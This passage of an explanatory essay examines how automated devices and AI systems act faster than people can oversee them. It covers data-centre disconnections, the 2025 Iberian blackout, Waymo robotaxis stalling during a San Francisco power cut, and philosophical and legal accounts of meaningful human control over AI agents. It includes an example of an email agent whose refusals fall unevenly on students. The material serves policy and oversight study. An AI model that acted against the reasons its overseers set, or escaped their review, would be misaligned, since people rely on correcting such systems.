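Data centres also disconnect to protect themselves. Their computers and cooling equipment are sensitive to drops in voltage, so they switch to backup systems as soon as one occurs. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes what happened when many data centres disconnected at once.

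At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment cut off the line in 42 milliseconds and then tried to reconnect it, a routine step because many faults clear on their own. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit. The controls tried three times from each end of the line, and the first attempt from each end came at the same moment. Including the original fault, there were six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds and lowered the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

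About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. The utility had not disconnected any of them. Their own equipment had moved them to backup power, and it differed in how they would return:

| Equipment | When it leaves the grid | How it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | At a voltage dip | Automatically, once the voltage recovers |
| Flywheel with a diesel engine | At a voltage dip | Usually by hand |
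| Counter, typically set to three dips in a minute | At the last dip counted | By hand |

The counter explains most of the loss. Two dips came within about half a second of each other, and a third followed 15 seconds later. About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third dip and stayed off for hours. The reconnection attempts and the counter were each reasonable, since a utility wants its line back in service quickly and a data centre's owner has good reason to distrust a supply that has failed three times in a minute. The problem came from their combination, which neither side had planned for.

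According to NERC, the grid's operators had not anticipated a loss of this kind. Grid operators have historically planned for the sudden loss of large power stations, and much less for that of large customers. The frequency, normally 60 Hz, rose only to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it back down.

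The disconnection was over before anyone could have read an alert, so the operators could do nothing about it. They had time to correct the voltage afterwards, and the data centres' staff decided when to reconnect. As with the leak valve that stays closed until someone resets it, reconnecting manually was slow, but it prevented the equipment from switching back to a supply that might fail again. If every data centre reconnected at once, however, demand on the grid would jump suddenly, so NERC wants utilities to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

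In NERC's account, each data centre responded to the voltage at its own connection. Voltage changes reached them all through the shared power line, so they did not need to communicate with one another. NERC (2026) has since reviewed cryptocurrency-mining sites, which also reduced their demand when the voltage dropped during faults that the grid cleared normally.

A larger event on 22 July 2026 added feedback. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other eastern states, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7.56 a.m. The protection system cleared the fault properly, but 2,970 MW of data-centre demand transferred to backup power. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, and the high voltage caused a second wave of 1,099 MW to leave. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total of about 3,800 MW that PJM gives.)

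In terms of the formula above, the second wave was about 0.37 times the size of the first, and there was no third. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, well within the 30 that NERC's standards allow. They did well, but the cascade had already stopped by itself before they restored the balance. Nine minutes would have been too slow if *g* had been above 1.

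### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years. ENTSO-E's 49-member expert panel published its final report in March 2026.

The failure began with high voltage. A heavily loaded power line lowers the voltage around it, and a lightly loaded one raises it. Engineers explain this through reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between a source and electrical equipment without doing useful work on average. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that reactive power can't travel far without causing large differences in voltage, so each region needs its own means of absorbing it.

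Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage was. If a plant cut its output, it absorbed less reactive power and the lines leading from it carried less electricity, both of which raised the voltage. If the voltage got too high, protective equipment disconnected the plant, which raised the voltage again for the plants still running.

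Spain also had little margin between the highest voltage its rules allowed and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Elsewhere in Europe, the normal upper limit for 400-kilovolt (kV) lines is 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV at times. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the same rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants had protection set even lower and disconnected while the voltage on the main grid was still within its limit.

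The timeline below combines Bialek's account with slides from ENTSO-E's expert panel, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The right-hand column shows the time remaining until 12:33:24, when the last link to France disconnected and left the Iberian grid on its own.

| Time | Event | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Five minutes of swings in voltage, power and frequency begin | 30 min |
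| 12:19 | Three minutes of slower swings begin | 14 min |
| 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants start to cut output, by about 500 MW in all; smaller ones disconnect | 84 s |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation | 27 s |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | 8 s |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces | 7 s |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts | 5 s |
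| 12:33:21 | The main lines to France open | 3 s |

In the half hour before the collapse, operators calmed the swings by reconnecting ten transmission lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. These steps also raised the voltage, because reconnecting lines and cutting exports left each line carrying less power, and switching off the reactors reduced the grid's capacity to absorb reactive power.

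By 12:32 the swings had stopped and about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have lowered the voltage, but Spanish operators switched reactors manually and didn't have time to decide on the switching and carry it out. In France, Bialek notes, about half the reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly. Twenty-seven seconds is plenty of time for a driver to take over a car, but these operators had to work out why the voltage was rising across half a country and which equipment would help.

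The automatic defences were fast enough, but their designers had built them to handle a shortage of power, not high voltage. As plants disconnected, the frequency fell, and load shedding began to cut off customers so that demand would match the remaining supply. This made the high voltage worse, because the customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power and their demand had been keeping the lines loaded. According to Bialek, the investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid either.

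After the Granada transformer was lost, people had less than half a minute to intervene, but ENTSO-E's slides put the first significant voltage variations at 10.30 a.m., two hours before the collapse. The US research institute EPRI reports that voltages at many locations rose into the emergency range during the morning and reacted too strongly to the operators' own actions. Bialek, however, writes that voltages were within the limits that day. The disagreement may come partly from Spain's unusually wide limits, which allow some worrying voltages.

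Even with two hours' warning, some measures took too long. Only ten conventional power stations were available to control the voltage, fewer than usual because of a fire at another station. The operator called up one more, but the grid collapsed before it connected. Several of the ten absorbed less than 75% of the reactive power requested. The most useful decisions would have been made months or years earlier, about the rules for wind and solar plants and whether to leave reactors under manual control. Portugal, where wind and solar plants above 1 MW help control the voltage, had no such trouble until Spain's collapse brought down its grid too.

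### What was networked and what was local

ENTSO-E's summary of causes lists swings on the grid, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and generators disconnecting, among other factors, but it does not include IoT devices. The overvoltage protection that disconnected large plants responded to the local voltage and didn't need a command. Nothing in the panel's findings suggests an attack on connected equipment.

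Rooftop solar is less clear-cut. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that household systems disconnected as the voltage rose, again through protection inside each inverter. pv magazine reports that local network companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, and that the two manufacturers supplied theirs voluntarily and in aggregate. So some of these inverters were probably networked, in that they reported to their makers, even though grid companies couldn't monitor or control them.

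Shared signals may have played a part before the first large disconnection. Power Magazine lists schedule changes, market signals and protective disconnections among the reasons that plants cut output, which large solar plants can do very quickly. ENTSO-E's slides compare some of these changes to switching equipment on or off. When many owners follow the same price, they can change their plants' output at the same time without intending to. The panel could not explain every change, and nobody has established how much of the final voltage rise came from prices.

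| Case | What the devices responded to | What passed over a network |
|---|---|---|
| German solar inverters | Local frequency | Usually nothing |
| US data centres, 2024 | Local voltage, and in many cases a count of dips | Nothing that triggered the transfer |
| Spanish generators, 2025 | Local voltage | Schedules and market signals for some plants |
| Spanish rooftop solar, 2025 | Local voltage | Reports to some manufacturers |

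Securing networks or taking devices offline may not prevent mass reactions, because the decisive reaction in all these cases was local. A network connection can make things worse by distributing a bad command or setting, but it would also have given German grid companies a cheaper way to correct their bad setting and let Spanish operators monitor rooftop solar systems.

Missing records also limit what people can learn afterwards. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that several plant owners had no fault recordings, and that clocks at different sites were not synchronised well enough to establish the exact order of events. The physics broadly supports reading the three large losses (355, 727 and 928 MW) as a chain in which each loss caused a bigger one, but without those recordings the panel could not determine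 why some of the plants disconnected.

### When many devices need one operator

The devices in the electricity cases acted without human approval. Other machines stop and wait for a person in uncertain situations. Whether this preserves live control depends on how many machines rely on the same person.

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one operator can look after. The simplest estimate is

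fan-out ≈ unattended running time / attention time + 1

where the unattended running time is how long a machine can work before it needs help, and the attention time is how long the operator spends helping it. If each machine runs for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 20/1 + 1 = 21. While one machine is getting its minute, the other 20 are working, and by the time the operator has helped them all, the first needs help again.

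This calculation assumes that requests arrive one at a time. If 30 machines request help at the same moment, the operator reaches the first immediately and the last after 29 minutes, with an average wait of 14.5 minutes. Even with 21 machines, the number the formula allows, the last would wait 20 minutes if all the requests came at once.

Difficult conditions also change both numbers in the formula. In an emergency, a machine may need help every 10 minutes instead of every 20, and each problem may take two minutes to fix instead of one. The fan-out then falls from 21 to 10/2 + 1 = 6, so a company that hired enough operators for an ordinary day would have less than a third of the staff it needed.

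The building manager with fifty closed valves has the same problem. In an earlier example she needed two minutes to find out whether a closure was justified, which was fast enough for one false alarm. At that rate she would reach the fiftieth building after 98 minutes. If every building had a clinic with enough stored water for 20 minutes, she could check at most ten before the water ran out.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

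A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 strained this kind of arrangement. A substation fire left nearly a third of the city without electricity and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the affected area.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but that "a concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in place for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over, then returned them to its depots in waves.

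The Voice of San Francisco reports that supervisor Bilal Mahmood cited 1,593 stoppages at a hearing before a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026. The figure came from data Waymo had given the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. A spokesperson said just over 800 cars had entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but it appears to have counted stoppages as cars.

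Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all of them had been helping cars in San Francisco at once, each would have had about 11 cars, well below the 21 in the example above. The actual number may have been much higher, since some assistants were presumably off duty or helping cars in other cities. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

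The daily totals also give no reason to expect a backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had required a request, spread evenly over those 11 hours, the assistants would have received about 11 requests a minute, and 70 people could have kept up even if each request took six minutes. Waymo's explanation, that requests spiked, is therefore plausible, and Chinmay Jain, its director of product for driving behaviour, told the supervisors that requests increased towards the evening. But fewer staff on duty or much longer calls would also explain the delays, and the figures made public at the hearing aren't enough to show which of these happened.

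A spike in requests can cause delays that outlast it. Suppose cars send 100 requests a minute to a team that can answer 70. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take almost nine minutes to reach the front of the queue. If the rate then falls to 50 a minute, the queue still takes another half hour to clear.

The robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed to images of this and noted that someone might have to move one car before another could go. An assistant who handled each request separately could tell a car to proceed when it had nowhere to go. A stalled car blocks the road, which stalls more cars and makes each problem slower to solve. This is a form of the feedback seen on the grid.

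The city's emergency services had to wait in a separate queue. Staff at the Department of Emergency Management called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Mahmood said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds. The mayor reached a Waymo executive almost at once, but that was lucky and isn't a reliable procedure.

Because of the delays, people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, and first responders removed at least two of the cars. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator in January that its stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small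 number of instances". That may be accurate, but the number of instances is a poor measure of harm, since blocking one ambulance can do more harm than delaying many shoppers.

When one car is unsure about a junction, stopping is usually reasonable, because other drivers can go round it and an assistant can answer within seconds. But hundreds of cars that stop on the same evening can block the roads that an ambulance needs. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure. The distinction is useful but hard to apply here, because the software's rule for requesting help determines how much work the staff receive.

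Waymo set up the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. It says that they worked during smaller outages and that it is now adapting them to its current scale. Germany's 50.2 Hz threshold was also a cautious rule that suited a small number of devices, and in both cases nobody changed the rule in time as the number grew.

The managers who could suspend the service were probably best placed to prevent the jam. They had hours to decide, while an assistant with a full queue had seconds for each car. They kept the service running partly because, according to testimony at the hearing, the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, and partly because they did not want to abandon passengers mid-trip. As in Spain, the useful time to intervene was before the queue or the cascade had started, when the case for acting was weakest.

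Waymo has since changed how its cars handle a large power cut. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Jain said the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to contact an assistant. This should greatly shorten the queue, because one decision replaces hundreds of separate approvals. But the alert is also a new signal shared by many cars. If it covers a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, or stays in force after the power returns, every car that receives it could make the same mistake, and fewer would check with an assistant first.

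## What makes human oversight meaningful when there is no time to intervene

Waymo's remote assistants had authority over the cars that stalled in San Francisco, but for part of that evening they couldn't use it quickly enough to keep the streets clear. The manager of the clinic's building has the same problem every time the leak valve closes. Laws and ethical guidelines nevertheless call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight. Researchers disagree about what counts as such oversight, and particularly about whether someone must be able to intervene while the device is acting.

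### A real chance to step in

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They give four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that she can do something that changes the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it;
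- self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other people's interests.

On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. How much of each is enough depends on the setting. Competence isn't a separate condition because it works through the others, for example by helping a trained person recognise a fault sooner.

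Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that weakens the conditions for meaningful oversight, rather than listing time as a condition itself. A person with only a few seconds' warning may not find out what is happening, and a person who can override the system only for a split second may not reach the button. But they don't rule out very fast decisions. In their example, someone sees that a factory robot is milliseconds away from injuring a worker and slams the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, though they accept that others might not.

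Taken literally, the example wouldn't work, since even the fastest group of drivers in the takeover studies needed most of a second. With slightly more time it would, because stopping the robot is obviously right and the person has nothing to diagnose. The leak valve is harder, since either closing it or leaving it open could be the mistake. When the cleaner tips over the bucket, the people in the building are in very different positions:

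| Person | Can they stop the closure? | What do they know? |
|---|---|---|
| Caretaker beside the bucket | Yes, if a switch is a few steps away | There is no leak |
| Person at the panel, without a camera | Only if the valve is slow | The sensor is wet |
| Manager with a phone in her pocket | No | Nothing until she reads the alert |
| Nurse in the clinic | No | The clinic needs water |

Only the caretaker has both the power and the knowledge to prevent the closure, but he may not do it. If the owner would blame him for a flood but not for a clinic without water, his safest course is to let the valve close.

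In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives several examples of people who had formal authority but made little use of it. In Polish job centres, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more inclined to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests first.

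These people generally had much longer than seven seconds to decide. More time alone would therefore not make oversight effective if a person lacks information or has reason to fear the consequences of using her authority.

EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because it is the last chance to prevent harm. If only this kind counted, only the caretaker could oversee the leak valve. Sterz and colleagues define oversight more broadly, to also include reversing a faulty decision and adjusting a system's settings. Under that definition, the manager can oversee the valve effectively even though she can't stop it from closing. She has months to examine the rule and, if the clinic has stored water, some minutes to get the supply back on.

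### Whether to set a minimum number of seconds

If people need time to judge, a regulator could require a minimum review time. Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, gave a rough idea of what is too short when he testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee (House of Commons, *ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2019). He said that people often rubber-stamp automated decisions so that an organisation can claim a human made them. He called this "quasi-automation", an apparently automated process with "three to five seconds where somebody is looking over this". He said a review is meaningful only if the person has enough time, training and support to understand the decision.

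Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has proposed that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack. Policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik argues for this minimum in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026). It would apply by default to attacks on people or on platforms such as ships, but commanders could waive it when they needed to. It would exclude systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells, because those systems may have only milliseconds to work.

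Viteznik bases the five-second figure partly on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. In her reading, drivers with less than about three seconds can't build even a minimal awareness of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Five seconds is halfway between the two. For an upper limit, she cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions worsened the identification of friendly and enemy forces.

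Neither comparison supports five seconds very well. Some drivers in the takeover studies had a poor grasp of the traffic after seven seconds even though they could see the road, whereas a naval officer may have to judge whether software has matched a radio signal to the right ship. The ten-second finding concerns out-of-date information, not the effect of taking ten seconds to think about current information.

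Viteznik also cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. The operator had less than ten seconds and did not prevent it. She acknowledges that this doesn't prove a five-second minimum would have helped. Five seconds is also within the range Wagner used to illustrate rubber-stamping. A minimum could still be useful as a default, because anyone who wanted a faster system would have to justify it. However, meeting the minimum would not show that the operator had understood what they approved.

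In the clinic's building, a five-second wait before the valve closes would let out an extra 1.7 litres in a real leak. It would give a person watching both the panel and a camera time to stop even the fast valve, but it would not help the manager, who needs two minutes even when she is awake. The right minimum wait depends on who is watching and how they can find out what has happened, so a single number for all connected devices would be too short for some people and needlessly long for some devices.

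### Control through the reasons a system follows

Some philosophers define control in a way that doesn't require anyone to be operating the machine. The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes that merely involving a person guarantees little if the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) therefore started from "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, a person has guidance control over an action if it comes from her own ability to respond to reasons, even if she could not have acted differently at that moment.

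*Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes two conditions for meaningful human control of a machine. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs or uses it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this approach with classic control engineering, which concentrates on the causal link between a controller and a machine, whereas tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour changes when people's reasons do.

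Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain tracking as a test of what would happen if things were different. A system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. The reason for closing the leak valve is a leak, so to track it, the valve would have to meet two requirements:

- if there were a leak, it would close;
- if there were no leak, it would stay open.

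The valve normally meets the first requirement but fails the second when a bucket tips over. It also does not track the clinic's need for water, since it would close whether the clinic was empty or a nurse was halfway through a procedure.

On this account, the false closure is outside human control because of the rule the valve applies, not its speed. A valve that took ten minutes to apply the same rule would fail the same test if nobody intervened. The valve could do better, without being any slower, if it also checked for an unusual flow in the pipe.

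The tracing condition depends more on the people. A manager could satisfy it if she chose the rule, understood how the sensor could go wrong and accepted responsibility for the result. If she left and her successor never learned about the rule, the installer or manufacturer might still satisfy the condition, but the link between the valve and anyone who knew about the clinic would be weaker.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, developed the tracking condition for dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or software can drive. They distinguish reasons by how close they are to the action. Proximal reasons are immediate and specific, such as the intention to brake now, while distal reasons are more remote and general, such as a plan to get home safely or a commitment to protect other road users. A car can respond well to every proximal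 reason, such as an intention to slow down or merge, and still fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

Designers partly choose whose reasons a machine responds to. According to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving system may respond more to the proximal reasons of the driver or to the distal reasons of people higher up the chain of design and operation. An automatic leak valve in a clinic closes too quickly to respond to anything the manager decides at the time, so it can respond only to reasons somebody built in earlier. Whoever chose the rule "if wet, close" built in the aim of preventing floods but not that of keeping the clinic supplied with water.

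### When reasons set in advance don't fit the case

General aims may lead to the wrong action in a particular case. Baum and colleagues accept much of this objection. Following the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, they assume that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Water on the basement floor is a reason to close the valve if a pipe has burst, but a reason to keep it open if the water comes from sprinklers putting out a fire. Nobody can list every such exception beforehand.

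According to one proposal, human oversight can be meaningful without anyone intervening in the moment, provided that people can revise the instructions they set. The person who deploys an AI agent would write a "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand control back to a person. The entries would be defaults that allow exceptions. After the agent has run for a while, the person would examine what it did and revise the agenda.

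In the main example, an agent handles the correspondence of a researcher who leads a group. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full calendar or short notice. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask late. The researcher would approve each refusal on its own. She recognizes only from the pattern that she had a commitment to her students that she never wrote down.

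This answer works well for an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour, because a week provides plenty to learn from and most mistakes are small, but it is weaker for a valve that closes by mistake once every few years. The manager would learn about the missing exception only after the clinic had lost a morning's work, and she might have changed jobs before the revised rule was needed.

The manager could learn faster by testing. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out a draft agenda in simulation or in an isolated environment. For the leak valve, she could pour water over the sensor one Sunday and see who loses their supply. She would also need to repeat the test when the tenants change, because a test in March, before the clinic moved in, would have found nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues likewise call for a broader revision when a person's role or circumstances change. They conclude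 that nobody should yet deploy the technology for high-risk purposes if it can't follow an agenda or can't show people what it did.

Another objection concerns whose reasons should count. The manager may care mainly about keeping her insurance premium low, and a valve could serve that aim perfectly. Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system must track normative reasons, which count for or against an action, and not just whatever motivates its controller. On that view, the clinic's need for water matters whether or not the manager thinks about it.

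But if a clinic's need for water is a reason for anybody to keep the water running, a valve's response to that reason doesn't show who is responsible for the valve. Baum and colleagues answer that reasons enter the agenda through people's roles. The manager has to consider the clinic because she manages the building it rents. This works where the roles are clear, but in a building with an owner, a managing agent, an installer and a cloud provider, each might believe that someone else was supposed to ask about the tenants. Baum and colleagues restrict their account to a single supervising person and leave such arrangements to later work.

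### When a veto makes things worse

*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, taking into account the risks that human intervention introduces. By that standard, a veto can fail even when a person uses it conscientiously.

Automatic emergency braking, for example, applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. If the driver had to approve the braking and took 1.5 seconds to do so, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) would cover about 21 metres before it began to slow. If a stationary car is 25 metres ahead and hard braking reduces the moving car's speed by 8 metres per second every second, braking immediately stops it after about 12 metres. With the 1.5-second delay, it has only about 4 metres left in which to brake and hits the stationary car at roughly 40 km/h.

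Crash data suggest that braking without waiting for a driver's approval prevents many crashes. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which brings together US regulators and carmakers, reported in January 2025 on cars from model years 2015 to 2023. It estimated that automatic braking reduced crashes in which a car hit the one in front by 46% in the oldest models and 52% in the newest, but reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%. The study compared cars with and without automatic braking. None of the systems waited for approval, so the study doesn't directly measure how requiring it would affect the number of crashes.

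These systems also brake when there is nothing to hit, which can cause a collision with the car behind. In 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, stepped up an investigation covering nearly 3 million Hondas after drivers reported sudden braking for no apparent reason. Such reports can't show how often this happens, because many drivers never complain and some who do may not have noticed a real hazard. NHTSA's automatic braking rule, issued the same year, included tests for false activation, in which a car has to drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. The regulator's remedy was to make the sensors and software better at recognizing real hazards, rather than to have the car ask the driver first, which would have removed most of the benefit.

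The same comparison gives a rough test for a veto on the leak valve. Let *p* be the proportion of wet readings that are false. Suppose that during the waiting period a person cancels a false closure with probability *c*, which avoids harm *H*. In a real leak, the wait causes extra damage *D*, and the person wrongly cancels the closure with probability *w*, which lets the leak run on and causes damage *F*. The veto is worthwhile only if

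*pcH* > (1 − *p*)(*D* + *wF*)

As an invented example, suppose that half of all wet readings are false and that a lost morning costs the clinic €2,000. A ten-minute wait lets out 200 litres and causes €500 of damage. The manager wrongly cancels 2% of real closures, causing €30,000 of damage each time. Her mistakes therefore add an average of €600 per real leak, slightly more than the damage from the wait. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × (500 + 600) = €550 per wet reading. In the daytime, with a caretaker in the basement, she might catch 90% of false closures, which makes the left-hand side €900, so the veto is worthwhile. At night she might catch only 5%, which makes it €50, so the valve should close at once.

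*On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which even a correct intervention could do harm. A network of automated cars crosses a junction at high speed, each relying on the others to behave predictably. If any passenger could take over, every car would have to allow for that possibility. The loss of predictability could outweigh the benefit of the passenger's better decision.

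No such junction exists in ordinary traffic. McCoy and colleagues also give reasons to keep people involved. People can adapt to situations a machine has never encountered, and they tend to make different mistakes from machines, so one can catch what the other misses. They can also use moral judgement when rules are vague. People need time to do any of this, which the imagined junction doesn't allow but the clinic's stored water might.

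### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, investigators and the public may blame the person nearest to it, even if she could have done little. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Rights-Based AI in Cyber–Physical Systems* (Niazi, Hassani and Lee, 2026) attributes the operator's lack of meaningful agency to how her work, tools and incentives are organised.

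In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the fatal crash in Tempe. The safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case doesn't fit Elish's idea perfectly, because the operator had real control and neglected to use it. But federal investigators had also criticised Uber, and only the operator was convicted.

Suppose a leak valve's log records that the system alerted the manager at 2:14:07, received no response and closed the valve at 2:14:13. Someone reading the log later might conclude that she had failed to respond, although no one in her position could have responded in those six seconds. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends first asking why the system gave operators more alerts than they could manage, and then asking why an operator missed one.

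Baum and colleagues try to keep someone responsible without making her a scapegoat. They separate blame from answerability, the duty to explain and justify the outcome to the people it affected. The person who set up the system is answerable for harms that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify her decisions nor offer an excuse.

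The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies by distinguishing the opportunity to act at the moment of harm from an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The manager had no chance to stop the valve at 2.14 a.m., but she had months to find out who depended on the water.

Baum and colleagues developed this account for AI agents, but it also gives plausible results for different versions of the false closure:

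| What happened | Who must answer |
|---|---|
| The manager never reviewed the rule after the clinic moved in | The manager, who may also deserve blame |
| The log showed earlier false closures and she didn't read it | The manager, who may also deserve blame |
| She set the valve to stay open during clinic hours, but it closed anyway | The manufacturer, for failing to make the valve follow the setting |
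| She took every reasonable precaution and something unforeseeable happened | The manager, without blame |

More than one party may owe a full explanation for the same closure. The manufacturer's responsibility doesn't reduce the manager's, or the other way round, which makes it harder for a company to hold only the operator responsible. Philosophers distinguish answering for an outcome from being blamed for it, but that distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. A manager whose employer summons her to explain a flooded basement will probably feel blamed, and may start choosing the settings that are easiest to defend.

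Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies on the use of algorithms and argued that people often can't perform the oversight such policies expect. Requiring oversight can then legitimise a flawed system, because people assume somebody will catch its mistakes. He wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Operators have caught errors in some automated systems, and better design can help them. In one approach, software produces a set of possible answers that is very likely to include the right one, and a person decides only when the set contains more than one answer. For some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. But these tasks leave time to choose, so the reply is of little help when a person has only two seconds.

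Green's demand for evidence is easy to apply to the leak valve. Before the owner claims that the manager can veto a closure, he could send her ten test alerts at unannounced times, including at night, and count how many she answers correctly before the valve would have closed. EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that institutions publish the results of tests of human oversight. For most connected devices, testing the oversight would cost much less than the oversight itself.

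### What the law requires

Several provisions in European law and recent international guidance call for human control and might apply to connected devices. Four of the main texts cover quite different things, and none sets a minimum time for a person to decide.

| Text | What it covers | Does it cover the clinic's valve? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | No, if the valve only follows a fixed rule |
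| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about people, made solely by automated processing of personal data | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Powered machines with moving parts, and some related products | Possibly, depending on how the valve is built and sold |
| Multinational guidance of December 2025 | AI in operational technology | Only if AI is involved |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy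 and context.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

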